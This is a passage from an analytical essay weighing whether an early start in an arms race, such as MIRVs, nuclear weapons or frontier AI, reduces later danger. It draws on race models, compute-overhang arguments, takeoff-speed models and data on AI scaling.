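| Strategic warheads, 1980 | 10,000 | 6,000–7,500 |

The American warhead total more than doubled, although the number of missiles hardly changed. The Soviet total at least tripled, and later in the 1980s it also passed 10,000. The United States led in MIRVs by about five years on land and seven at sea, but it did not use that lead to get a ban or a low limit. By the late 1970s, many American strategists feared that large Soviet missiles with MIRVs could destroy the Minuteman silos. Single-warhead missiles could not have posed that threat at anywhere near the same cost.

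In December 1974, just after helping to negotiate a tentative limit of 1,320 MIRVed missiles on each side, Kissinger told reporters that he should have considered "the implications of a MIRVed world" more carefully when the decision was made. Krepon doubts that a lack of thought was the problem. On July 13, 1970, Kissinger had sent Nixon a memo explaining that American land-based missiles would become vulnerable once the Soviets deployed MIRVs too. Kissinger seems to have understood the later race quite well and accepted it in exchange for an immediate advantage. In 1979 he told the Senate that both countries would have been better off without MIRVs, and by 1983 he wanted to eliminate multiple warheads, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Rise and Semi-Fall of MIRV*.

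The Soviet Union might well have built MIRVs eventually without an American example. That would make p high, but starting early did not lower q. The decision can therefore be justified only by what MIRVs added to American security during those few years, and it's hard to find a benefit large enough to outweigh what came after.

The United States took decades to undo the decision. It retired its ten-warhead Peacekeeper missile in 2005 and later reduced the Minuteman force to one warhead each. These reductions may not last. CSIS's *The Case for Re-MIRVing America's ICBMs* argues that, now that the New START treaty has expired, the United States should put multiple warheads back on its Minutemen to offset growing Russian and Chinese arsenals.

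### How often do people resist a tempting technology?

Two decisions are too few to show how often states hold back from building something they could. A few researchers have collected many more cases, mainly to learn whether anyone could slow down AI.

The legal scholar Matthijs Maas, in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), describes strategically promising technologies that people delayed, abandoned or never built, though many had thought them inevitable. States undertook or considered some 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes and gave up most of them. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all dropped radiological weapons, which would have spread radioactive dust. Edward Teller's proposed ten-gigaton bomb was never built. In an online comment, Maas described a collection of about 160 candidate cases, many of which still needed proper study.

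Maas counts restraint for any reason, including cost, bureaucratic quarrels and mistaken beliefs about the law. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* counts only cases where someone could expect a substantial gain from a technology but passed it up because of harm to others or ethical concerns. A general who cancels a weapon because it doesn't work would not count. By October 2023, AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* listed three cases the group had investigated and eleven plausible ones it hadn't.

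The three are geoengineering to cool the planet, nuclear power, and trials that deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. Korzekwa (2023), in *What we’ve learned so far from our technological temptations project*, draws several lessons from them:

- Social norms are powerful when regulators can enforce them. A drug company that infected volunteers in defiance of the rules might not survive.
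- Regulators take the blame for approving something harmful but get little credit for approving something useful, so they tend to refuse.
- Scientists have most influence early on. Few published on cooling the planet with aerosols until a prominent climate scientist broke the taboo in 2006, and within two years the number of papers had grown more than twentyfold.
- Limits on use also slow development, because engineers learn by building. Nuclear plants stopped getting cheaper after about 1970.

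The third lesson also shows how fragile restraint can be when it depends on a norm among a few specialists. Korzekwa's main doubt is whether anyone was strongly tempted. Faster vaccines would have been very valuable to the world, but it isn't clear that the companies making them could have captured much of that value.

Maas adds some conditions that seem to have helped states hold back on their own: a long and uncertain development path with no profit along the way, control by a single institution, and public aversion. Maas thinks these are weak or missing for AI. MIRVs lacked most of them too, since they were cheap, were built on existing missiles, and had backers in both the Air Force and the Navy.

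None of this shows how often people resist a tempting technology. To estimate that, a researcher would have to list such technologies without knowing what became of them, and then count the ones people resisted. AI Impacts instead looked for likely cases of restraint by brainstorming, asking around and reading, and then chose promising ones. Such a search can prove that restraint happens, but it will find few cases like MIRVs. Maas argues that there is also a bias the other way, because people remember weapons that exist and forget those nobody built, or assume afterwards that the unbuilt ones could never have worked.

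It is also hard to tell restraint from lack of interest. Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, lists nuclear, biological and perhaps chemical weapons among valuable technologies that safety or ethics slowed down, then adds that maybe they "just aren't useful". Nixon's renunciation is hard to interpret for the same reason. The ABM Treaty and the naval treaty of 1922 are better evidence that rivals can give up weapons they want, and both covered weapons that were expensive and easy to monitor.

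The three cases that AI Impacts investigated are the wrong ones for a question about arms races, because none involved a government that feared a rival would get a weapon first. Weapons appear only among the cases it did not investigate. Secrecy would complicate any attempt to add them. A researcher compiling such a list in 1978 might well have counted the Soviet Union among the countries that had given up biological weapons, when it was secretly still developing them.

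## Does an early start leave fewer racers?

Gentzel's second reason for starting early is that it may keep the number of racers small, as in the treaties that limited battleships and missile defences, which had five members or fewer. This would help only if the early leaders kept latecomers out and a race with fewer racers were safer.

### How leaders keep others out, and how they draw them in

An early start could keep the field small in the following way:

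1. The leaders build up so much knowledge and equipment that a newcomer would need years of expensive work to produce anything useful.
2. They protect their allies, who then have less need of a weapon of their own.
3. No leader wants more armed rivals, so even leaders who are enemies can work together to refuse equipment to newcomers, punish them or bind them by treaty.

The leaders' success can also draw more countries into the race. Before anyone has built a weapon, a government has to risk a fortune on something that may not work, and the first successful test removes that doubt. Spies, departing employees and sellers of civilian equipment then spread the know-how, so followers pay less than the leaders did. The new weapon also frightens countries that have no ally to protect them. *Against racing to AGI* similarly argues that, in AI, one side's racing makes its opponents more likely to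 race.

### Whose bomb prompted whose

The table lists the nine countries that now have nuclear weapons. The last column simplifies, since most of these governments had several motives.

| Country | First test | What prompted the programme |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 1945 | Fear of a German bomb |
| Soviet Union (now Russia) | 1949 | The American bomb |
| Britain | 1952 | The Soviet threat, and a 1946 American law that ended wartime cooperation |
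| France | 1960 | The Soviet threat, doubts about American protection, and prestige |
| China | 1964 | American nuclear threats in the 1950s |
| Israel | None acknowledged | Hostile neighbours with much larger populations |
| India | 1974 | China's bomb, and prestige |
| Pakistan | 1998 | Defeat by India in 1971, and India's bomb |
| North Korea | 2006 | American military power, and the loss of Soviet support |

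Countries usually build the bomb because a rival has it or may get it, though Israel is the clearest exception. The longest chain of such responses runs from the United States to China, India and then Pakistan. At each step, a country that had just made itself safer by getting the bomb gave a neighbour or an enemy a reason to build one too.

Countries with nuclear technology also helped others get it, despite any shared interest in keeping the number of nuclear states small. The Soviet Union assisted China until 1959, France built Israel's reactor, and Canada supplied the reactor that made the plutonium for India's first nuclear test. In the 1970s the engineer Abdul Qadeer Khan took designs for uranium centrifuges from the Netherlands to Pakistan, and his network later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

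Even so, the bomb spread much less than many people feared. The best-known warning is from Kennedy (1963), who said in *The President's News Conference* that he was haunted by the feeling that there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 instead of four, and 15 or 20 by 1975. By 1975 only six countries had tested a bomb, and Israel had probably built one. Today there are nine nuclear powers, according to *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, 2026).

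Kennedy's forecast was conditional, though. He was arguing for a ban on nuclear tests, and said the spread might happen "unless we are successful". The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a partial ban that August, which still allowed underground tests. His figures show what a well-informed leader feared if diplomacy failed, so the low number today doesn't prove him wrong.

### Did it take an early race to keep the number down?

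Many countries never wanted the bomb, or looked into it and lost interest. Sweden, for example, studied a bomb for years and gave it up in the 1960s. The United States protected West Germany and Japan. In the 1970s it pressed South Korea and Taiwan, which both depended on it, to stop work that could have led to weapons. In *IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) give part of the credit to the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, under which the nuclear powers share civilian nuclear technology with countries that promise not to seek weapons.

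Neither Sweden's loss of interest nor the offer of civilian technology depended on the superpowers having raced. American protection is different, because an ally facing Soviet nuclear weapons wanted a protector that had them too. Washington and Moscow could also push the treaty through more easily because they were far ahead of everyone else, and neither wanted a West German bomb. This is the best nuclear evidence for Gentzel's claim, but it supports having a lead, which the two countries would have kept with a small fraction of the warheads they built. American protection also didn't stop two allies, Britain and France, from building bombs.

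The race also made it harder to persuade other countries to hold back. In January 1965 the Committee on Nuclear Proliferation, chaired by Roswell Gilpatric, warned President Johnson that others were unlikely to abstain indefinitely if the superpowers kept racing. In the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the nuclear powers promised to work towards disarmament in return for the others' restraint. SIPRI reports that the treaty's review conference ended in May 2026 without an agreed final document, the third in a row to do so. Germany and several other European countries now want nuclear-sharing arrangements with France and Britain to supplement the American ones, which suggests that allies hold back only as long as they trust their protector.

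Gentzel may still be right about what a slower start would have led to. If nobody had built a bomb by the 1970s, dozens of countries would have had reactors and trained physicists, centrifuges would have made enriched uranium cheaper, and no nuclear-armed state would have existed to protect or restrain those countries. But they would also have had no rival's bomb to fear, and that fear started most of the real programmes. The record fits a more complicated account than Gentzel's: the example of the leading nuclear powers helped raise the total from one to five by 1964, and their protection and pressure then helped keep it low.

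### Is a race among few safer?

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) provides the standard model of this question. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the chance that its AI works as intended. If it doesn't, the result is a disaster worth 0 to everyone.

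A safe win is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to each other team, where e is enmity. A team with an e of 1 considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster, while a team with an e of 0 doesn't mind who wins.

When no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, the teams settle on a common safety level s as follows:

1. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning in place of a rival is worth s × e.
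2. The cut adds ε to the risk of disaster if that team wins, which happens with probability 1/n when there are n teams.
3. The team stops cutting when the gain equals the loss, so (ε/μ) × s × e = ε/n. This gives s = μ/(n × e), up to a maximum of 1.

Extra teams reduce safety because each team is less likely to win and so loses less by making its own AI dangerous. The table shows the risk of disaster, calculated from the model's formulas with μ set to 2, which means capability can vary twice as much as safety.

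| What each team knows | 2 teams, e = 1 | 5 teams, e = 1 | 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 5 teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Only its own | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

Five teams are more dangerous than two in every row. But adding teams can reduce the risk when teams know only their own capability and capability matters a great deal, because only weak teams then take risks and a larger field is less likely to have a weak winner. With μ at 4 and e at 0.5, the risk falls slightly, from 4.7% with two teams to 4.0% with five.

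In this model, knowledge makes the race more dangerous because a leader who can see a close runner-up cuts safety to stay in front. Teams that know nothing don't have this reason to cut safety.

The model supports the idea that fewer racers are safer, but it fixes the number of teams from the start, so it can't be used to test whether an early start reduces the number of racers. An early start could also raise the risk if it left fewer but more hostile teams. If each team knows only its own capability and μ is 2, going from five fairly friendly teams (e = 0.25) to two bitter rivals like those of the Cold War (e = 1) would raise the risk of disaster from 17% to 33%.

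### What later models changed

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, dropped the assumption that the highest score always wins. In their model, luck also matters, and a small lead may change the odds a lot or only a little. When capabilities are public, states that learn they are far apart compete less, but states that learn they are close cut safety drastically. Openness is safer than secrecy in the model unless a small lead nearly guarantees a win, which largely reverses the 2013 warning about states knowing one another's capabilities.

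How far behind a latecomer is also affects the danger. According to *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a follower that is far behind, or only moderately hostile, does not use a risky technology unless it catches up. A very hostile follower that is closer behind will cut corners because it sees no other way to win. So a lead large enough to make rivals give up could reduce the danger, but a modest one could increase it.

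*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) offers weak support. Pairs of volunteers repeatedly chose between a safe move of one step and an unsafe move of one and a half, which raised their own risk of a setback if they won or tied. They tended to choose the unsafe move more often when they were behind or when their opponent had just chosen it. The researchers had planned to test two other explanations, the size of the risk and people's attitudes to risk, and neither explained the choices. The effect of position was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest analyses. Nobody could decline to enter the race, so the experiment cannot show what deters newcomers.

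A technology's danger may deter fewer racers than one would expect. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. When more firms compete, they shift resources towards speed. Above a certain number of firms, they keep racing even though each expects achieving AGI to leave it worse off. Dziuda told the University of Chicago's public policy school (UChicago Harris, 2026) that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had taken part, so it may as well take part and hope to win.

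*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) uses illustrative numbers to show how the risk of catastrophe depends on the number of companies racing. It starts from a published scenario in which three companies race and the risk is 75%. In the resulting model, the risk would be 53% with two companies and 81% with four or five. If the three companies followed a common rule on how much computing power to use for research, the risk would fall to 6%. Getting three companies to cooperate would therefore reduce the risk far more than having only two that still race. The 75% starting risk is only an assumption, so the comparison is more useful than the percentages.

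Gentzel could answer that two companies would find it easier to agree on such a rule. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, show that even two may fail. In their model, each firm can permanently stop developing at any time, and above a certain level of danger each prefers to stop if the other does. If each sees immediately when the other stops, the race ends by the time danger reaches that level, and the same reasoning applies to more than two firms. If news of a stop travels too slowly, both may continue until disaster. They always continue until disaster if each thinks the other is likely to be the kind of firm that never stops. Having fewer firms probably makes monitoring easier, but a long and hostile race can destroy the trust the two survivors would need.

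### Have the leaders in AI deterred anyone?

So far, success in AI has attracted competitors. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and in 2023 Elon Musk started xAI and a Chinese hedge fund manager founded DeepSeek. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that a leading company can pull its rivals towards safer practices, but he concedes that "being ahead also accelerates the field".

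The leaders have not pulled far ahead, either. Elsewhere in the essay, Amodei writes that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models (reproduced in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). He was explaining why a six-week delay was a real sacrifice, so he had some reason to stress how close the race is. Many of the strongest models with downloadable weights, which anyone with enough hardware can run and modify, are Chinese, so they probably trail the best closed models by at least as much.

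In Gan's model, a company a year ahead of two equal rivals wins the commercial prize only 55% of the time. Each rival still has a better than one-in-five chance of winning, so it has little reason to give up.

Cost does keep most organisations out of the race, including most universities and small companies. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in 2023 that GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million to train, and in 2024 Amodei put the cost of models then in training at about $1 billion. The richest companies and governments can still pay that, and a leader has most reason to worry about them.

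Followers can also spend less. In September 2024 OpenAI previewed its first model that works through problems at length before answering. About four months later, in January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a similar model with downloadable weights. DeepSeek said the final training run of the underlying model cost under $6 million, excluding earlier research and experiments.

AI companies do something roughly similar to protecting allies when they sell access to their models. Most businesses would rather rent a good model than train one, so the leading companies have probably kept many customers from becoming competitors. Renting is less attractive to a government that fears losing access in a crisis.

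The leaders can also make their work harder to copy. One reader of StanislavKrym's post has the impression that Anthropic and OpenAI have made it much harder for Chinese companies to use distillation (training a model on another model's answers), and that these companies are starting to fall behind as a result. If this is right, the leaders are holding followers back with a precaution they could take just as well while developing more slowly.

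## Does advancing AI early prevent a sudden jump later?

A company that cannot keep rivals out of the race might still do some good by moving fast, if early progress makes later progress more gradual. The best-known version of this argument is in OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond*, a 2023 essay by Sam Altman. It concerns the length of what forecasters call "timelines", the time left until AGI, and "takeoff", the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it.

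*Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* quotes Altman as writing that many people at OpenAI thought the "safest quadrant" was short timelines with a slow takeoff. On this view, if AGI came soon, there would be less of a compute overhang, so takeoff would probably be slower, and developers might find it easier to coordinate. A slow takeoff would give developers time to learn by experiment how to make AI safe, and society time to adapt. Gentzel had made much the same argument in 2020.

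However, Altman suggests in the same essay that the most advanced developers may at some point need to agree to limit how fast they increase the compute used to create new models.

*Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff* is the fullest attempt to reconstruct the argument, written by two outsiders who did not entirely accept it. They grant that a slow takeoff would be even safer after long timelines, so the argument depends on the claim that reaching AGI soon makes a slow takeoff more likely.

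### Four things "overhang" can mean

Readers disagreed about what Altman meant by compute overhang, because the phrase can refer to at least four things:

- Developers may be able to spend much more on training than they do. If AGI comes soon, most of this room is still there, so in this sense short timelines mean a larger overhang.
- After a long delay, chips may be so cheap that a small group could quickly train a dangerous system. An early start does reduce this overhang, and it is probably the one Altman had in mind.
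- The world may already have enough chips for AGI and lack only an idea. The longer the idea takes, the more chips are waiting for it. Research reduces this overhang, but larger training runs may not.
- The chips that trained a model can afterwards run many copies of it. A reader of AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* estimated that GPT-4 took about 10,000 chips to train but could run on about eight. Larger training runs tend to increase this overhang.

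An early start can therefore shrink one overhang while enlarging another.

### How large a jump would a pause cause?

In this invented example, spending on the largest training run starts at 1 unit and triples every year until it reaches 81, the most developers can or will pay. Each year, a unit of spending also buys 1.5 times as much compute as the year before. In the last column, nobody trains a larger model for five years, and then a developer spends the full 81 units on one training run.

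| Year | Spending without a pause | Compute per unit of spending | Largest run without a pause | Largest run with a pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 3 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 1 |
| 2 | 9 | 2.3 | 20 | 1 |
| 3 | 27 | 3.4 | 91 | 1 |
| 4 | 81 | 5.1 | 410 | 1 |
| 5 | 81 | 7.6 | 615 | 615 |

The largest run grows 615-fold in a single step after a pause, compared with at most 4.5-fold in a year without one, and nobody can study the systems in between. The pause created only part of that jump. Cheaper hardware accounts for a factor of 7.6. The remaining factor of 81 comes from higher spending, which was already that far below its ceiling in year 0. The pause only kept developers from raising it gradually. If the same pause had begun after spending reached its ceiling, the jump would have been 7.6-fold.

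The size of the jump also depends on how spending resumes after the pause. If it restarts at its old level and triples, the first new run is 23 times as large as the last one, rather than 615 times. If chips also haven't improved during the pause, the new run is only three times as large. Better algorithms would make the effective jump larger, by another factor of 243 if researchers had tripled what developers could get from each unit of compute every year of the pause.

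AI Impacts argues that the danger depends on whether the limit ends suddenly and whether developers can then catch up with where they would have been. It expects the outcome to fall somewhere between full catch-up and none. Developers learn from each training run how to do a larger one, and they use their models to earn money, attract staff and speed up research. A pause interrupts all of this, so developers are unlikely to return fully to the old path in one step. A government could also avoid a sudden end to the limit by raising it a little each year.

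### When does early spending slow takeoff?

The main objection to Altman's argument is about timing. Gloor (2023), in *Why I'm in favor of immediate action in compute governance*, sets it out for transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did:

1. During a build-up, training compute grows quickly because developers spend more and hardware gets cheaper.
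2. Once spending reaches its ceiling, compute grows only about as fast as hardware improves.
3. If transformative AI arrives after that point, early spending can make takeoff slower, because developers have already used up the room to spend more.
4. If it arrives during the build-up, developers still have plenty of room to spend more, whether or not they started early. Early spending then mainly brings the date forward.

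Using the same invented numbers, suppose developers raise spending ninefold a year instead of pausing, and reach the ceiling in year 2 rather than year 4. Takeoff starts when the largest run reaches a certain size and lasts until runs are ten times larger.

| Size of run at which takeoff starts | Normal build-up | Early build-up |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | Starts in year 2.0, lasts 1.5 years | Starts in year 1.2, lasts 1.1 years |
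| 300 | Starts in year 3.8, lasts 5.1 years | Starts in year 3.2, lasts 5.7 years |
| 2,000 | Starts in year 7.9, lasts 5.7 years | Starts in year 7.9, lasts 5.7 years |

If takeoff starts at 20, early spending brings it forward by ten months and also shortens it. If takeoff starts at 300, early spending makes it begin about seven months sooner and last about seven months longer, so developers lose time before takeoff but gain the same amount during it. If takeoff starts at 2,000, early spending doesn't change it, but does give researchers stronger systems to study in years 1 to 3.

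So Altman's argument works best in a fairly narrow range, where AGI needs enough compute that early spenders reach their ceiling first, but not so much that everyone would have reached it anyway. Gloor thinks that relying on a late arrival requires more confidence about timelines than anyone should have. One could instead accept worse odds if transformative AI comes soon in exchange for better odds if it comes late. Gloor doubts this too, because slowing down too late could be irreversible and slowing down too early may do little harm.

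A more detailed model supports the same conclusion. Davidson (2023), in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, defines takeoff as the time from AI that could readily do 20% of the world's cognitive work to AI that could do all of it. Using Davidson's best guess for the compute needed to train AGI, the model gives a 25% chance that takeoff lasts less than a year. If AGI needed only a hundred-thousandth as much compute, the chance would be about 40%. In this model, AGI that is easier to build arrives sooner and has a faster takeoff.

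Short timelines are therefore a sign that takeoff may be sudden. This doesn't refute Altman, because learning that AGI is easy to build is different from choosing to build it sooner. But anyone who wants to shorten timelines needs evidence that doing so would make takeoff gradual enough to outweigh that risk.

### A model in which early investment backfires

*An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research*, also from 2023, concludes that early investment makes takeoff more abrupt, contrary to the initial hunch that it might make takeoff more gradual. In the model, AI capability depends on investment, hardware efficiency and software efficiency. Each can grow only by a fixed total amount, and takeoff starts when capability reaches a fixed level. If developers reach that level by spending more, they have made less progress on hardware and software by then, so more of that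 progress is left to come during takeoff.

A second, even more important assumption is that larger training runs need larger computer clusters, which can then run more copies of the finished model as automated researchers. These copies use up the remaining software improvements faster.

The results depend on when takeoff comes:

- With long timelines, investment reaches its maximum before takeoff in any case. Early investment then gives people more time with capable models but does not change the speed of takeoff.
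- With short timelines, using up the room for investment three times as fast more than doubles the top speed of takeoff, from 24 to 52 on the model's scale. Without the automated researchers, it rises only from 25.5 to 28.

Nearly all the extra speed comes from the assumption about copies, which the writer admits could be a large overestimate. The post took 33 hours of work, and its speeds are in powers of ten per year, which shouldn't be taken literally, so the direction of the effect is more believable than its size.

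The model supports only some kinds of pause, though. Halting research on software efficiency would leave more improvements to be made during takeoff, just as extra investment does. The writer therefore thinks work on efficient software could make takeoff safer, while larger training runs could make it more dangerous.

One commenter objected that the room to spend more doubles every couple of years as the world makes more AI chips, so rapid spending would give it less time to grow. This is the best reply on Altman's behalf, but it assumes that the chip industry would grow as fast without the early spending.

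### Does early progress create the chips for a later jump?

The supply of AI chips probably would not have grown as fast without ChatGPT. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), a newsletter from a research institute that tracks AI trends, ChatGPT's success set off an investment boom, and Nvidia's AI-related sales more than quadrupled in 2023. By the end of 2025, chipmakers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s, the Nvidia chip that Epoch uses as its unit. OpenAI's computing power grew from about 100,000 H100 equivalents at the end of 2023 to about 1.7 million two years later.

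A fast start therefore uses up some of the room for larger training runs but also creates more, which would raise the ceiling in the invented example. The extra chips can also run more copies of a finished model.

Chips need not pile up during a pause. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* points out that frontier AI relies on a very specific supply chain, which gives governments leverage. They could limit the production of chips as well as their use. But one way of enforcing the first option in AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* is to make companies spend all their compute on running existing models. A pause enforced that way would leave every chip ready for a sudden return to training.

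Ideas are harder to limit. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates that the compute needed for a given level of AI falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. If that continued long enough during a limit on training, people might be able to train a dangerous model on a single consumer chip, and the limit would be useless.

But research may slow down too when nobody can do large training runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the measured gains to a few changes that help more at larger scale. The most important was the switch from an older design, the LSTM, to the transformer, which underlies today's language models. In the experiments, the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM at a very small scale and 26 times as efficient with thirty times more compute. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* similarly reports that developers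 needed a lot of compute to find and confirm the largest advances. If so, a pause in training would leave fewer proven ideas ready to use when it ended than the usual estimates imply, though an untested idea could still turn out to be very powerful once someone tried it at scale.

### Is time during takeoff worth more?

Even if an early start lengthens takeoff, it leaves less time before takeoff begins. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff* argues that this trade-off can be worthwhile. During a slow takeoff, safety researchers can experiment on very powerful systems, regulators can respond to dangers they have seen, and the public can get used to each generation of AI before the next one arrives.

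The value of an early start depends on how much time it adds during takeoff for each year lost now, and how much more useful that time is. If an early start loses a year now and adds six months during takeoff, the gain equals the loss when time during takeoff is twice as valuable as time now. One reader of the post thought it was ten times as valuable for alignment research, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend.

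Gloor doubts that the best time for safety work is still to come. Gloor thinks AI will probably speed up the easy parts of research first, while the hardest parts of alignment stay hard. ChatGPT had also just made politicians willing to listen, and Gloor feared that they might not stay willing. But Gloor concedes that if someone had trained GPT-3 years earlier at enormous expense, alignment research would probably have been more useful in the meantime. That would have been a one-off gain, because GPT-3 showed what kind of AI was coming, and building later models early may not help as much.

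Another reader tried to settle the question with two imaginary worlds. In the first, takeoff is fast whatever companies do, and humanity's chance of survival is 0% if they speed up and 1% if they don't. In the second, overhangs matter and alignment is only tricky, and speeding up raises the chance from 5% to 50%. If the worlds are equally likely, companies should speed up, because doing so raises the average chance from 3% to 25%. But almost all of that difference comes from the assumed rise from 5% to 50%, which is the point in dispute.

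The argument that advancing AI early makes coordination easier looks much weaker now than it did in 2023. Its defenders could then say that there were only a handful of frontier developers, all Western and most worried about safety. They expected delay to bring in more competitors, but rapid progress brought in DeepSeek and xAI within the year.

### What the figures since 2023 show

If the argument is right, three more years of rapid progress should have reduced the possible size of a sudden jump. The table gives yearly growth rates from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), updated in November.

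| Trend | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| Compute used to train frontier language models | 5-fold since 2020 |
| Cost of training them | 3.5-fold |
| Chip performance per dollar | 1.49-fold since 2023 |
| Computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter | 2.5-fold since 2024, after about 6-fold in 2023 |

Multiplying the growth in cost by the growth in performance per dollar gives 5.2, close to the growth in training compute. Spending therefore accounts for about three-quarters of that growth, measured in doublings. AI is still in the build-up phase, when, by Gloor's argument, spending early mainly brings the date forward.

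Companies could also still do larger training runs. The largest run that Epoch AI knows of, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. The largest known data centre has the computing power of 1.5 million H100s. At 40% of its top speed, it could do about nine times as many operations in three months. Companies may already have done larger runs without disclosing them, in which case there is less room to grow.

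The room for developers to scale up quickly could run out in a few years. Epoch AI estimates that the five best-equipped developers used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. If OpenAI and Anthropic started with a combined 20% and their compute kept growing a third faster than the total, they would use about 80% within five years. Investment in AI chips and data centres is approaching $1 trillion a year, almost 1% of world output. Once the leading developers use most of the supply, they could maintain their current growth only if that investment more than doubled every year, which Epoch thinks is feasible only if AI greatly speeds up the economy. Epoch also expects developers to stop lengthening their training runs in about 2027, when the runs reach nine months.

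If takeoff doesn't begin until the 2030s, spending in the 2020s may well have made it more gradual. But many of the people closest to the technology expect it sooner. In the title of a November 2026 update, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, predicts an intelligence explosion in 2027. OpenAI says in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it is making strong progress towards an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

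### A jump that needs no new chips

An intelligence explosion in this sense would come from AI improving its own software on existing chips. Early spending on training does not reduce this possibility, and AI has already begun to speed up AI research. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents now finish 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. They do well at checking training runs but fail three-quarters of the time at writing the complex code that runs finished models.

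Estimates of how much AI speeds up coding overall vary widely. In August, the AI Futures Project cited a study that found AI made coding only 1.04 to 1.2 times as fast, which is probably an underestimate, and a survey of Anthropic staff whose average estimate was 4 times as fast. One of the project's forecasters settled on an estimate of twice as fast.

In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) asks whether such a speed-up could sustain itself with no extra chips or human researchers. In the model, this requires AI to become able to do a growing share of research tasks, and also to become more efficient, so that each chip does more work on the tasks AI can already do. If AI becomes able to do new tasks too slowly, the tasks that only people can do limit the pace of research. If efficiency improves too slowly, the fixed stock of chips has to cover more and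 more tasks without enough gain in the work each chip does. With estimates from recent data, progress keeps accelerating in 49% of simulations, ranging from 0% in the fifth with the slowest efficiency gains to 85% in the fifth with the fastest.

The pace of efficiency gains is one of the least certain numbers in AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study that puts them at 2- to 6-fold a year, while Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* guesses 10-fold, with a likely range from 2 to 50. Much of the gain may come from better training data, or from larger training runs that make old ideas work better. The more the gains depend on larger runs, the harder it becomes to get an explosion in AI capabilities from existing chips.

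The number of chips does not appear in Tadepalli's condition for an explosion, so a larger stock would not prevent one. But more chips can run more automated research, so an explosion that did happen would go faster. The boom since 2023 therefore has a drawback as well as any benefits.

There is no sign yet of the slower progress that an early start should bring. Epoch's index of AI capabilities has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. The rise has been steady, with no sudden jump.

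The fast progress since 2023 has probably not made a sudden jump less likely. It has used up some of the room to increase spending, but it has also helped pay for millions of chips and brought automated research closer. It did give researchers and governments three years with increasingly capable systems, which is the strongest point in Altman's favour. Whether it also makes takeoff slower depends mostly on how much compute AGI turns out to need, and Altman may still prove right if developers reach their spending limits before they reach AGI.

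## Does the argument justify racing China to advanced AI?

The belief that somebody will build advanced AI anyway was one reason for OpenAI's founding. On May 25, 2015, Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that humanity could "almost definitely not" be stopped from developing AI. Since it was going to happen anyway, he thought it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first, and he suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI". The two men founded OpenAI with others that December, and the email later became an exhibit in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI.

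In the earlier model's terms, Altman put p close to 1 and left out q. He didn't say that a new laboratory would stop Google, and it hasn't. He seems to have thought that advanced AI would do less harm if someone other than Google developed it. That can be a reason to start, but only if the newcomer really is better than the company it hopes to beat. Founders tend to believe this of themselves. Musk and Anthropic's founders later seem to have reached a similar view of OpenAI.

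Anthropic's stated reason for building powerful AI is that a careful company can change how its rivals behave, which does not depend on finishing first. Amodei writes that when many organisations can build powerful AI, the danger depends heavily on how they build it. When recruits choose Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies become much more interested in the practice after a few such messages. He denies that this "race to the top" means rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI.

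The evidence for this is Amodei's own account, but the mechanism is plausible among companies that compete for the same staff. It is much less plausible for Chinese companies, which mostly hire from a different pool of people and answer to another government. On China, Amodei instead argues that democracies must not let authoritarian states build AI first.

### The case for a democratic lead

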